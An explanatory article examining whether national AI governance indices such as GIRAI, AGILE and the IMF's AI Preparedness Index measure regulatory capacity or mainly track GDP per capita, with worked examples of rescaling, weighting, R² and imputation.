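# Do AI governance indices measure regulatory capacity or national income?

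## What do AI governance indices claim to measure?

An AI governance index ranks countries by combining many facts about how each state handles artificial intelligence into a single number. Statisticians call such a number a composite indicator because its makers rescale, weight and combine separate indicators to produce it. The label also applies loosely to any country index that scores AI governance, readiness or preparedness, in whole or in part.

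Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, traces the idea of an AI index to the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who in 2017 called for one covering investment, research output and technical achievement. Consultancies, universities, campaign groups and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since built their own rankings. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the ranking of the British consultancy Oxford Insights, report that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark.

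Rich countries tend to rank highest. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a ranking from Beijing, reports that scores generally rise with GDP per capita across its 40 countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (GIRAI; Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks Norway first of 135, with Burundi, Chad, Afghanistan and South Sudan in the last four places. There are exceptions, such as Nigeria, which ranks 38th, just above New Zealand and Singapore.

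This pattern has two possible explanations. A government that can pay for good lawyers, engineers and inspectors probably does regulate better, and a sound measure should show it. The ranking could instead reflect wealth itself, through broadband lines or national reputations, and be much the same without any assessment of AI policy. In that case, a minister could learn as much from a table of GDP per capita.

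### Seven indices and their stated aims

Puerta Pereira sorts the indices by subject. Those from Oxford Insights, the IMF and Stanford University cover the development and adoption of AI. GIRAI and the index of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, cover governance and responsibility. The Global AI Index of the news company Tortoise Media covers both subjects. Readers don't always make this distinction. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists the Oxford and Tortoise indices among the tools that help governments and industry assess the state of AI governance.

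The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* concerns readiness to adopt AI throughout an economy. Stanford ranks countries by "vibrancy", which *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) offers a basis for comparing national policies, which it rates for their fit with democratic values. Security Informed (2024), a trade outlet, describes the Tortoise ranking as measuring both total AI capacity and capacity relative to population and economy.

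| Index and publisher | Latest edition | Countries | Question the publisher poses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, Oxford Insights | 2025 (eighth), revised January 2026 | 195 | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | 69 indicators of policy, infrastructure and the wider economy |
| AI Preparedness Index, IMF | 2023 data, revised December 2024 | 174 | How prepared is an economy to adopt AI? | Official statistics and surveys, some of them of perceptions |
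| AGILE Index, four Beijing research centres | 2025 (second) | 40 | Does governance keep pace with AI development? | Policy documents, research output, risk exposure |
| GIRAI, Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 (second) | 135 | Do countries turn responsible-AI principles into commitments and practices? | Public documents that in-country researchers collect; 15 outside indicators |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, CAIDP | 2026 (sixth) | 90 | Do AI policies and practices fit democratic values? | 12 metrics, mostly from official documents |
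| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, Stanford | 2025, data to 2024 | 36 (2024 release) | How active is a country in AI? | Public data on research, investment, skills, laws |
| Global AI Index, Tortoise Media | 2025 (sixth) | 83 (2024 edition) | Which countries lead in AI investment, innovation and implementation? | 122 indicators (2024 edition), many not specific to AI |

The indices are updated often, and a new edition sometimes measures something different. The latest figures for the CAIDP row come from *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, a May 2026 presentation by CAIDP's director (Rotenberg, 2026). The latest Stanford figures come from *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), and the latest Tortoise figures come from a company blog post, *Global AI Index 2025* (Comland, 2025). As of late October 2026, the latest Oxford Insights edition was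 from 2025. Earlier editions concerned a government's readiness to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition replaced that question with one that covers health, education, skills and the management of harms, so a country's 2024 and 2025 scores aren't strictly comparable.

Two new indices have similar names. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) in July. The "Global AI Index 2026" from WITSA (2026), a technology industry alliance, scores 105 economies on AI capability and is unrelated to Tortoise's Global AI Index.

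### From many indicators to one score

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the judgement hides in it. Take two invented countries and three indicators: points for published AI policy, internet users per 100 people, and an expert rating of the government from 1 to 7. These units can't be added together, so the compiler first puts each indicator on a common scale. The usual method, min-max rescaling, sets the lowest country in the sample at 0 and the highest at 100:

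rescaled value = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

| | Published AI policy | Internet users | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the sample | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Highest in the sample | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Country A, raw → rescaled | 8 → 40 | 91 → 90 | 5.2 → 80 |
| Country B, raw → rescaled | 16 → 80 | 37 → 30 | 3.2 → 30 |

Country A's rescaled value for internet users is 100 × (91 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 90. With equal weights, the composite is the mean of the three rescaled values, which is 70 for A and about 47 for B. If published policy instead counts for 60 per cent, internet use for 10 and the expert rating for 30, A scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 57 and B scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 = 60. Changing only the weights puts B ahead of A.

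The real indices follow the same steps with more layers. The IMF rescales each sub-indicator from 0 to 1, averages within four dimensions (digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, regulation), then averages the four. Adeleke and colleagues weight GIRAI's three pillars 60/10/30, as in the example. The pillars are AI policy, civil society engagement, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. The split derives from an exercise for the first edition, in which the core team divided 100 points among the pillars. Stanford takes its default weights from a panel of experts and lets users change them. CAIDP does not rescale. It gives a country 1 for a yes, 0.5 for a partial yes and 0 for a no on each of 12 metrics, and the total decides the country's tier.

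Under min-max rescaling, the best country in the sample scores 100, however good or bad it is in absolute terms, so compilers don't have to define adequate regulation. GIRAI's policy scores are an exception because they run from 0 to a fixed maximum of 22 points. Compilers also have to fill gaps in the data (imputation), usually with the average of similar countries.

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the components, penalizes uneven profiles. When Adeleke and colleagues audited GIRAI using alternative methods, geometric averaging changed the ranking most. Even under the milder, linear alternatives, only about a third of countries stayed within a band of five places, and about two thirds within ten. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly moved, so the compilers' choices matter most for countries in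 the middle.

### Regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to make rules, obtain information, judge compliance and enforce the rules, which is different from having rules on paper. Suppose a law requires companies to test AI software before they sell it to hospitals. The state then needs the legal power to demand the test records, staff who can tell a sound test from a weak one, and a penalty it can impose in practice, perhaps on a foreign firm with a larger budget than the regulator's. If any of these is missing, the law still exists, but compliance depends on the companies' goodwill.

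Readiness to adopt AI is different from capacity to regulate it. An economy with fast internet, skilled workers and few trade barriers may take up AI quickly whether or not anybody supervises it. The IMF says its index concerns adoption and advises against using it for ranking. One of the index's four dimensions, "regulation and ethics", comes closer to measuring regulatory capacity, but it has only two components. One combines general ratings of government effectiveness and of voice and accountability. The other is a survey of how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, on which a legal system might score well because it places few restrictions on those businesses.

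A strong AI industry does not imply a strong regulator, since a state could host leading developers but lack the laws or staff to inspect them. Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap in Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, which they class as "Governance Shortfallers" because their policy frameworks and governance tools lag behind their AI research and application.

Having an AI strategy is the easiest of these to confuse with capacity, because a strategy is a government document about AI, but strategies are also easy to produce. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI report, describes continued growth in the number of countries with formal strategies, especially among lower-income economies. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have a strategy, so having one no longer distinguishes them. A press statement on the 2026 GIRAI, which appears in the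 EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, warns that many countries adopting more strategies and laws still lack institutional capacity and enforcement tools.

Judging by their scoring rules, the indices measure less of this capacity than their names suggest. In the 2024 version of Stanford's tool, the policy and governance pillar consists of the presence of a national strategy, the number of AI laws passed, and mentions of AI in legislative proceedings. Frequent discussion of AI in parliament raises the count of mentions even if parliament takes no action. In Rotenberg's list of CAIDP's 12 metrics, four record whether a country has endorsed an international text, and one records whether it has an independent AI agency.

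GIRAI is more detailed, and its assessment of implementation was deliberately strengthened in 2026. Each of its 17 policy indicators is worth up to 22 points. The type of document can earn up to 12, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. Government programmes and projects can add up to 6 more. Provision for an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring together adds at most 1 point. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether these measures work.

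The AGILE Index has a pillar titled "AI Governance Effectiveness". The main findings that Zeng and colleagues report under it concern public trust in AI, the proportion of women among AI researchers, digital inclusion, open models and datasets, and academic publications. None of these measures whether regulators obtain information or enforce rules.

### Correlation, R² and construct validity

Correlation measures how closely the relationship between two quantities follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 (one falls at a constant rate as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (one rises at a constant rate as the other rises).

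R² measures the same relation by how much knowing a country's income improves a guess at its score. Without any information about the countries, the best single guess for all of them is the average score. Suppose the squared errors from that guess add up to 1,000. If guessing from the straight line that best links income to score reduces the total to 360, R² is 1 − 360 ÷ 1,000 = 0.64, so income accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in scores. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared, so the correlation here is 0.8. Income means GDP per capita, usually in logarithms, so that a doubling from $2,000 to $4,000 counts as much as a doubling from $30,000 to $60,000.

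A high R² between national income and index scores doesn't settle an index's construct validity, the degree to which its scores measure the concept it is named after. Suppose children aged five to twelve take a reading test. Older children should get higher marks. But a fraudulent test that secretly recorded height would also give them higher marks, and its results would correlate with true reading ability, since both rise with age. A strong link between marks and age therefore can't expose the fraud. Detecting it would require comparing children of the same age, examining the test's content, or checking whether high scorers can read a page. An AI governance index can be checked in the same ways, by comparing countries with similar incomes, examining its indicators, or checking whether high-scoring governments can regulate AI.

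### Three readings of the income link

The scores may mostly reflect national income. Wealth could raise them through indicators of things money can buy, or through experts who think well of prosperous countries and so rate their regulators highly. If so, when two countries have the same income but different scores, the difference would be mostly noise and should not correspond to a difference in how they regulate.

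Rich states may instead have more regulatory capacity, because regulators cost money and the skills they need are scarce and well paid in the private sector. If they do, the correlation between scores and income reflects a real difference in capacity, and the scores should also correlate with what regulators do, such as how many investigations they open or how much they collect in penalties. But if capacity followed income very closely, an index could be a valid measure of capacity and still add almost no information beyond GDP per capita.

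The remaining reading is that the scores mostly record published policy. A government could then raise its score by issuing documents, without its officials becoming any more capable, and poorer countries could do so about as easily as rich ones. That would weaken the link between scores and income, and it might explain a result like Nigeria's. Some link would remain, because drafting, translating and publishing policy also takes staff, and governments differ in how much they disclose. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may influence GIRAI's results. Iida and colleagues rank China eighth but think its true position is higher, partly because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

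Each reading could be right about a different part of the same index. In the invented example, country A gets most of its score from internet access and a good reputation, while country B gets most of its score from its documents. Their totals under the second set of weights are 57 and 60, which makes them look nearly equal on a single measure.

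## How closely do the scores follow GDP per capita?

Published estimates of how much of the variation in scores GDP per capita accounts for range from almost none to more than three quarters. The figure depends on the index, the countries in the sample and how income enters the calculation. There is little research, and the broadest comparison contains errors that affect its results.

### Seven indices, one equation

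Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, a working paper from Torcuato Di Tella University in Argentina, fitted the same equation to seven indices after putting them all on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = a + b × log(GDP per capita) + c × (1 for a country in Latin America or the Caribbean, 0 for any other)

The last term, a regional dummy, allows scores in that region to sit above or below those of equally rich countries elsewhere, and c is the size of the gap. The coefficient b is the number of points a score gains when the natural logarithm of income rises by 1, so a doubling of income goes with a gain of about 0.69b points.

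| Index and edition | R² | Points per doubling of income | Latin American gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2023 | 0.434 | 4.7 | −6.4 |
| Oxford Insights, 2023 | 0.393 | 4.9 | −9.0 |
| GIRAI, 2024 | 0.359 | 5.6 | −12.7 |
| AGILE, 2025 | 0.325 | 2.2 | −10.0 |
| OECD Going Digital, 2025 | 0.229 | 2.7 | −1.4* |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 0.179 | 2.6 | −4.8* |
| Stanford, 2024 | 0.026 | 1.0* | −1.4* |

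*Not distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

OECD Going Digital is a set of statistics on the digital economy, not specific to AI, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Income doubles six times between $1,000 and $64,000, so on these estimates the richer country would score about 34 points more on GIRAI, 28 more on the IMF index and only 6 more on Stanford's.

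The R² figures cover income and the regional dummy together. Adding a term to a regression of this kind never lowers R², so each figure is the most that income alone could explain in Levy Yeyati's data. In GIRAI and AGILE, where the Latin American gap is at least 10 points, region may account for a fair part of the R², but the table doesn't show how much.

Levy Yeyati calls the correlation between GDP per capita and the indices "mostly rather weak" in the main text, but describes the relationship as strong and statistically significant under the regressions. The first description is based on a table that correlates only one component of each index, innovation and research, with a variable labelled simply "GDP". The correlations are 0.70 for the IMF and AGILE, 0.59 for Oxford Insights, 0.37 for Tortoise, 0.22 for the OECD and 0.01 for Stanford. Half of these are not weak, and one component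 doesn't represent a whole index. The regressions use whole scores, so they are better evidence. "Strong" still overstates the link for an index like Tortoise's, where an R² of 0.179 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 at most. Statistical significance only means that the link is unlikely to be zero.

The sample sizes are a bigger worry, because some exceed the number of countries the index covers. In the notes to a chart of regional averages, Levy Yeyati counts 52 Latin American and Caribbean countries for the IMF index and 256 elsewhere, but the region has 33 independent states and the whole index covers 174 economies. His counts add up to 364 countries for the Oxford Insights index, which he elsewhere says covers 183, and to 78 for AGILE, which covers 40. He mentions repeated entries for the OECD data.

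If the regressions use the same rows as the chart, the effect on the results depends on how countries are repeated. Copying every country once would leave R² unchanged but make the results look more certain than they are, because the software would treat 78 rows as 78 separate countries. Copying only some countries would give them extra weight. Pairing a repeated country with the wrong income figure would lower R².

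The Stanford row has a separate fault. Levy Yeyati reports a Latin American gap for Stanford's tool, although he notes that the tool covers no Latin American country. A regression cannot estimate that gap without at least one such country. His table is probably a better guide to which indices follow income more closely than to how closely they follow it.

### A closer fit for the IMF index

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) provides an independent check on the largest of these figures. It used a Google language model to judge, for each of 124 countries, whether machines could take over each of about 18,800 work tasks and whether AI would be essential to doing so. It then compared the importance of AI in each country with the country's score on the IMF index. Across 117 countries the correlation is 0.899, but it falls to 0.417 after controlling for log GDP per capita.

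So large a fall is possible only if income is closely tied to the IMF index, and the two figures set a minimum for that tie. Let r be the correlation between the IMF index and log income, and s the correlation between the Atlas measure and log income. If the adjustment takes income out of both measures, as is usual, then

0.899 = r × s + 0.417 × √(1 − r²) × √(1 − s²)

The first part of the sum is the correlation that runs through income, and the second is what survives without it. The value of s is unknown. Even the most favourable s can't bring the sum up to 0.899, however, unless r is large enough:

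r² ≥ (0.899² − 0.417²) ÷ (1 − 0.417²) = (0.808 − 0.174) ÷ 0.826 ≈ 0.77

Income therefore accounts for at least 77 per cent of the variation in the IMF index across these 117 countries, but at most 43 per cent by Levy Yeyati's figure. The regional dummy can't explain the difference, since it raises his R². The Atlas comparison leaves out about a third of the economies in the IMF index, and the two papers may measure income differently, for instance with or without an adjustment for local prices. Those differences would need an unusually large effect to produce a gap of more than 0.3 in R². Errors in Levy Yeyati's merged data seem the likelier cause, though his published tables don't prove it.

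The World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) compares the IMF index with economic complexity, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Across 125 countries, R² is 0.79. Complexity and income can differ, as in Kazakhstan, which depends on oil and mineral exports and has an upper-middle income but a low complexity score. But the two tend to rise together, so the IMF index probably follows income fairly closely too.

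Mandon also searched 67 historical, political and economic variables for reliable predictors of the IMF scores. Life expectancy, higher education and economic size in 1960 were among the variables associated with higher scores in 2023. Much of what the index records was in place long before any government had an AI policy.

The correlation between the Oxford Insights index and income can be roughly estimated from the IMF index. Levy Yeyati finds a correlation of 0.93 between the two indices. If the IMF index has a correlation of 0.88 with income, the minimum from the Atlas figures, then the Oxford index must have a correlation of at least 0.64 with income. That correlation would be about 0.81 if income were linked to the Oxford scores only through what they share with the IMF scores. These values give an R² between 0.41 and 0.66, compared with Levy Yeyati's 0.393. The estimate mixes different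 sets of countries and relies on one of his own correlations, so it shows only that his R² is probably an underestimate.

AI use is a helpful benchmark because it plainly depends on money. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. That share has a rank correlation of 0.83 with GDP per capita, a measure that compares the order of countries instead of the values themselves. The IMF index has a correlation of 0.88 or more, so it follows income about as closely as AI use does, or more closely. Levy Yeyati's regressions allow a correlation of at most 0.60 for GIRAI, which is clearly looser.

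Misra and colleagues estimate AI use by multiplying the share of Microsoft users who use AI by an estimate of the share of people with a computer or tablet, then scaling the result up to account for mobile phones. Device ownership rises with income, so part of the 0.83 comes from how the measure is built. Even so, the United States falls below the trend, with 26 per cent of working-age people using AI, compared with 59 per cent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

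### Logs, totals and the choice of countries

Much of the spread between estimates comes from decisions that have little to do with governance, such as whether to take the logarithm of income. Suppose seven invented countries have incomes of $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and so on up to $64,000, and each doubling of income goes with exactly 10 more points. The scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, so R² is 1. When plotted against income in dollars, they rise steeply among the poor countries and flatten among the rich ones, and R² drops to 0.77. The rank correlation is 1 either way, because taking logs doesn't change the order of countries. A paper that reports only the correlation with income in dollars will therefore tend to understate the link.

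Total GDP and GDP per capita can rank countries differently. India has a much larger economy than Estonia but a much lower average income. In the scores that Levy Yeyati tabulates, India leads Estonia by 27 to 9.5 on Stanford's index and by 24 to 12 on Tortoise's, while Estonia leads by 76 to 49 on the IMF's. Stanford and Tortoise give credit for volume, such as numbers of companies, models and papers, and large economies produce more of all of these. Both indices would probably follow total GDP more closely than GDP per capita, so their low R² against GDP per capita does not show that economic size has little to do with their scores.

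Al Mawla (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Inequality, and Economic Performance*, related AI readiness to GDP in 34 European countries, the United States and China. A result based on total GDP in this sample depends heavily on the two countries whose economies are far larger than the others. She also treats GDP as the outcome and readiness as one of its causes, the reverse of Levy Yeyati's regressions. A regression with a single predictor has the same R² in both directions, so R² can't show which variable causes the other.

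The choice of countries can have the largest effect on R². Suppose that across all countries, income accounts for 64 units of variation in an index's scores and other causes account for 36, so R² is 0.64. If the sample is then limited to richer countries and this halves the spread of log income, income's part falls to a quarter of its size, or 16 units, because variation is measured in squares. The other 36 units stay the same, so R² falls to 16 ÷ 52, or 0.31, even though a doubling of income still goes with the same number of points.

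Small, selective indices such as Stanford's and AGILE are exposed to this effect, while the IMF index includes many of the poorest countries. Part of the gap between the top and bottom of Levy Yeyati's table therefore comes from which countries each index covers.

When Mandon weights countries by population, R² between the IMF index and economic complexity is 0.70 for all 125 countries but only 0.45 for the 69 middle-income ones. He reads the drop as a sign that policy choices matter more in middle-income countries, which have money to spend but unfinished infrastructure. A narrower range of development would also lower R², even if policy mattered no more there than elsewhere. But a narrow range can't explain why R² is 0.70 again among the 43 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Population weighting may be part of the reason, since India's 1.4 billion people give it a very large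 weight in that group.

### Income groups in the AGILE Index

AGILE Index scores tend to rise with GDP per capita, but the 2025 edition describes the link less strongly than the first, which covered fewer countries. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported a "strong positive correlation" across 14 countries. Nine of these were rich (the G7, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), and the other five were Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In the 2025 edition, which covers 40 countries, Zeng and colleagues call the correlation "generally positive" and note that some poorer countries have fairly high scores while some richer ones do not.

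Fourteen countries are too few to support much of a conclusion. In 2024 China scored 68.5, second only to the United States, and the United Arab Emirates scored about 49, just ahead of India. Removing two or three countries like these would noticeably change the correlation.

The averages by pillar are more informative than either description.

| AGILE pillar | Rich countries, 2024 | Five large emerging economies, 2024 | High-income countries, 2025 | Middle-income countries, 2025 |
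|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 58 | 30 | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 65 | 55 | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 72 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 44 | 51 | 43 | 46 |

In 2025 the advantage of the high-income countries comes entirely from two of the four pillars, the level of AI development and governance instruments. The first covers research, infrastructure and industry, and isn't a measure of governance. The second covers strategies, laws, standards and participation in international bodies. A plain average of the four pillars gives 55 for the high-income group and 45 for the rest. Leaving out AI development cuts the gap from 10 points to about 5, so about half of it comes from the size and strength of countries' AI sectors.

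Income is related to parts of the other two pillars, despite their near-equal scores. The environment pillar combines a country's general readiness to govern, on which high-income countries tend to score higher, with its exposure to AI incidents, on which they tend to score lower because more incidents occur there. In the effectiveness pillar, Zeng and colleagues find that public awareness of AI, trust in it and optimism about it fall as GDP per capita rises, while the digital inclusion of vulnerable groups generally improves. Averaging such indicators largely cancels their links with income, so a pillar score could be almost unrelated to income even if each of its indicators is closely related to it.

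The differences between the 2024 and 2025 columns can't be read as a trend, because the number of indicators rose from 39 to 43, the method of filling in missing data changed, and the poorer group grew from five large countries to a more varied set.

### Setting the 2026 GIRAI ranking against income

*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest ranking with a wide spread of incomes. Every fifteenth country in it, starting from fifth place, makes a sample of nine, from the Netherlands to Niger, which is enough to show how a rank correlation works. Each country gets one rank for its GIRAI score and another for its GDP per capita, with the richest first. Their incomes are far enough apart that the GDP order is the same with or without an adjustment for local prices.

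| Country | GIRAI rank | Order by score | Order by income | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Austria | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Croatia | 35 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 50 | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Argentina | 65 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gambia | 80 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Armenia | 95 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tunisia | 110 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Niger | 125 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

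The squared differences add up to 22. With n countries, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 22 ÷ (9 × 80) = 1 − 132 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.82

That is almost the same as the 0.83 for AI use, but the match means very little because, with only nine countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

The result depends heavily on which countries are sampled. Taking every fifteenth country from first place instead of fifth gives Norway, Belgium, Kyrgyzstan, India, El Salvador, Azerbaijan, Bhutan, Antigua and Barbuda, and Burkina Faso, and the same calculation then gives just under 0.5. Most of the weakening comes from Kyrgyzstan, which ranks far higher than its income would predict, and Antigua and Barbuda, which ranks far lower. Antigua and Barbuda lacks data on five indicators, and the index's statistical audit could not rule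 out that its rank is determined by the estimates used to fill those gaps rather than by its policies.

The ranks are also uncertain. Within the ranges from Adeleke and colleagues' audit, Kenya could fall to 59th and Argentina could rise to 51st, so the two could swap places. Gambia and Armenia could also swap. If both pairs swapped, the first sample's correlation would rise from 0.82 to 0.92. A sound estimate needs all 135 countries, each matched to its income.

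The full table includes exceptions to the correlation. The United States is 27th, and Kyrgyzstan, a lower-middle-income country, is 31st. Nigeria, in the same income group as Kyrgyzstan, is 38th, two places above Singapore. The published ranges overlap within both pairs, so whether Nigeria really outranks Singapore depends on how the scores are calculated. Singapore is far from the top either way, since its range runs from 38th to 51st. On the IMF index, Singapore is first in the world.

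Other rich countries rank lower still. Qatar is 52nd, the United Arab Emirates 55th, Saudi Arabia 67th and Kuwait 90th, all behind Kenya. Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, is 11th, ahead of Australia, Japan and Canada. The ranking therefore cannot reflect wealth alone, although it follows income very closely at the bottom of the table.

Income alone doesn't explain the pattern at the top of the table. All 20 EU members in the ranking are in the top 35, and 15 of them are in the top 20. GIRAI's researchers sometimes accept an international law as the equivalent of a national one. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which would help every member state whether or not its own government had done much. Bulgaria, one of the poorest countries in the EU, is 15th, just above Belgium and five places above Austria. Most EU members are rich by world standards, so some of the correlation between GIRAI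 scores and income may reflect EU membership more than wealth.

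## How does income get into the scores?

GDP per capita is not an indicator in the IMF index, AGILE or GIRAI, but scores on all three rise with it to some degree, and their lists of indicators and weights show how. Some of the links are reasonable, since any measure of whether people can afford the internet should rise with income. More troubling links include the estimates used to fill in missing data, which can pull a country's score towards the level typical of its income group, whatever its government does.

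The details below about Oxford Insights' 2024 edition come from *Data Critique*, a web page from a University of California, Los Angeles project that used the scores.

| Index | Parts and weights | Number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2023 | Digital infrastructure; human capital and labour policy; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics: 25% each | 10, 11, 6 and 2 |
| GIRAI, 2026 | AI policy 60%, civil society engagement 10%, enabling conditions 30%, less a penalty of up to 10% for government misuse of AI | 17, 5 and 15, plus the penalty |
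| AGILE, 2025 | AI development; governance environment; governance instruments; governance effectiveness: 25% each | 9, 4, 13 and 17 |
| Oxford Insights, 2024 | Government; technology sector; data and infrastructure: one third each | 40 in all |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | Policy capacity; governance; AI infrastructure; public sector adoption; development and diffusion; resilience: weights not established | 69 in all |

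The compilers average the indicators in stages, so an indicator has more weight when its group contains fewer of them. In the IMF index, each of the ten infrastructure indicators makes up 2.5 per cent of the total score. Each of the two regulation indicators makes up 12.5 per cent, so a single World Economic Forum survey measure counts as much as five infrastructure indicators.

### Indicators that are almost income

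One of the ten infrastructure indicators in the IMF index is the cost of internet access as a percentage of monthly national income per head:

cost share = price of a connection ÷ monthly income per head

If a connection cost $20 a month everywhere, it would take 20 per cent of income where the average is $100 a month, 10 per cent at $200, 5 per cent at $400 and 0.4 per cent at $5,000. Min-max rescaling from 0 to 1, reversed so that a smaller share of income scores higher, gives the four countries 0, 0.51, 0.77 and 1. With equal prices, the indicator depends only on income. Scores also rise fastest at low incomes, so the doubling from $100 to $200 adds more to the score than the twelvefold rise from $400 to $5,000. Real prices do differ, partly because some governments regulate telecoms better than others, so the indicator also reflects policy to some extent.

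Another of the ten is the number of secure internet servers per million people, and five more count telephone lines, subscriptions or internet users per 100 inhabitants. Households and firms pay for all of these. These measures suit an index of readiness to adopt AI, but they are very weak evidence about a regulator.

Not every IMF indicator works like this. A poor country could match a rich one on the share of women among science and engineering graduates or on public education spending as a percentage of GDP.

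GIRAI includes an indicator similar to the internet-cost one, which measures how affordable devices are for the poorest 40 per cent of the population. AGILE includes income more directly. Its measure of a country's general level of governance uses the United Nations' Human Development Index, one of whose three components is income per head. But that measure carries about 4 per cent of the AGILE total and combines the Human Development Index with other data, so income itself accounts for less than 1 per cent.

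### General ratings of institutions

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) combine many existing sources, mostly data on perceptions, into six country scores, such as rule of law and government effectiveness. None of the six is about AI. Three of the four AI indices use them, and the fourth, Oxford's, used them until at least 2024.

GIRAI takes the WGI Rule of Law score as one of 15 enabling conditions, which together make up 30 per cent of the total. The others are:

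- egalitarian democracy, civil society's power to hold government to account, and access to public information
- device affordability, the gender gap in mobile internet, and digital skills
- labour rights, consumer protection and public service delivery
- cybersecurity, data protection and data sharing
- peacefulness and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources

No single enabling condition carries more than 3 per cent of the weight. Adeleke and colleagues include these conditions because they are structural factors that affect how feasible and effective responsible AI governance is. That is a fair reason to think they help cause good regulation, but it does not make them a measure of it. In the first edition of GIRAI, these figures were coefficients that adjusted the other scores, so they could add little for a country whose other scores were near zero. Now they add points directly,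 so a country with no AI policy and no civil society activity, but 70 out of 100 on enabling conditions, would score 21. In the index's main report, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report an average of only about 35 across all 135 countries.

The low-carbon electricity share fits poorly in this group because its correlation with Rule of Law is just 0.14, and a poor country with large hydroelectric dams can do well on it. Yet when the statistical audit of GIRAI left out one indicator at a time, removing this one changed the ranking most, by a total of 34 places across all countries. That is small for 135 countries, so if enabling conditions tie GIRAI to income, they do so jointly.

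The WGI supply the ratings for one of the two regulation indicators in the IMF index. *Data Critique* lists the WGI as a source for most of the government pillar in Oxford's 2024 edition, alongside a World Economic Forum survey of executives. Because the total includes so much general data, a new AI policy may barely change it. Oxford Insights warned in its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) that it could not always link a change in an indicator to a particular policy or event.

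Zeng and colleagues base AGILE's measure of general governance readiness on the WGI and several digital and development indices. High-income countries' lead on the WGI could reflect better institutions or a halo effect among the people who supply the ratings. Either way, an AI index that uses these ratings also picks up their link with income. Indices can also borrow from one another in several layers, as when Oxford's 2024 edition drew on GIRAI, or when a composite for twenty middle powers reuses other indices.

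### Gaps that compilers fill from the income group

GIRAI and Oxford's 2024 edition fill most gaps in their data with the average for countries in the same region and World Bank income group. Adeleke and colleagues first look for an earlier figure from the same source. If there is none, they use the peer average, and if a country has no peers in its region, they widen the region but keep the income group.

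Take an invented index of ten equally weighted indicators and a country with data on seven, averaging 50. The total depends on how the compiler fills the other three:

| Source of the three missing values | Values | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of low-income peers | 20, 25, 30 | 42.5 |
| Average of high-income peers | 70, 75, 80 | 57.5 |
| The country's own average | 50, 50, 50 | 50 |

The seven known facts are the same in each row, so the 15-point difference comes from income group alone. If the true values were 60, 65 and 70, the country should score 54.5, and being poor would have lowered its score by 12 points.

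The method also inflates R². Suppose income accounts for half the variation in an indicator, 50 units out of 100. If a third of the countries lack data and each receives a value that reflects only its income, the unexplained part shrinks from 50 units to about 33 while the explained part stays at 50. R² rises from 0.5 to 0.6 without any new data.

Income-group averages can still be the best available guess for missing values. A country's phone prices probably resemble its neighbours' prices more than they resemble its own rule-of-law score, and Adeleke and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. But a government that does much better than its income would predict loses that advantage wherever the compiler fills a gap with the group average. These are the governments that could show whether an index measures anything besides income.

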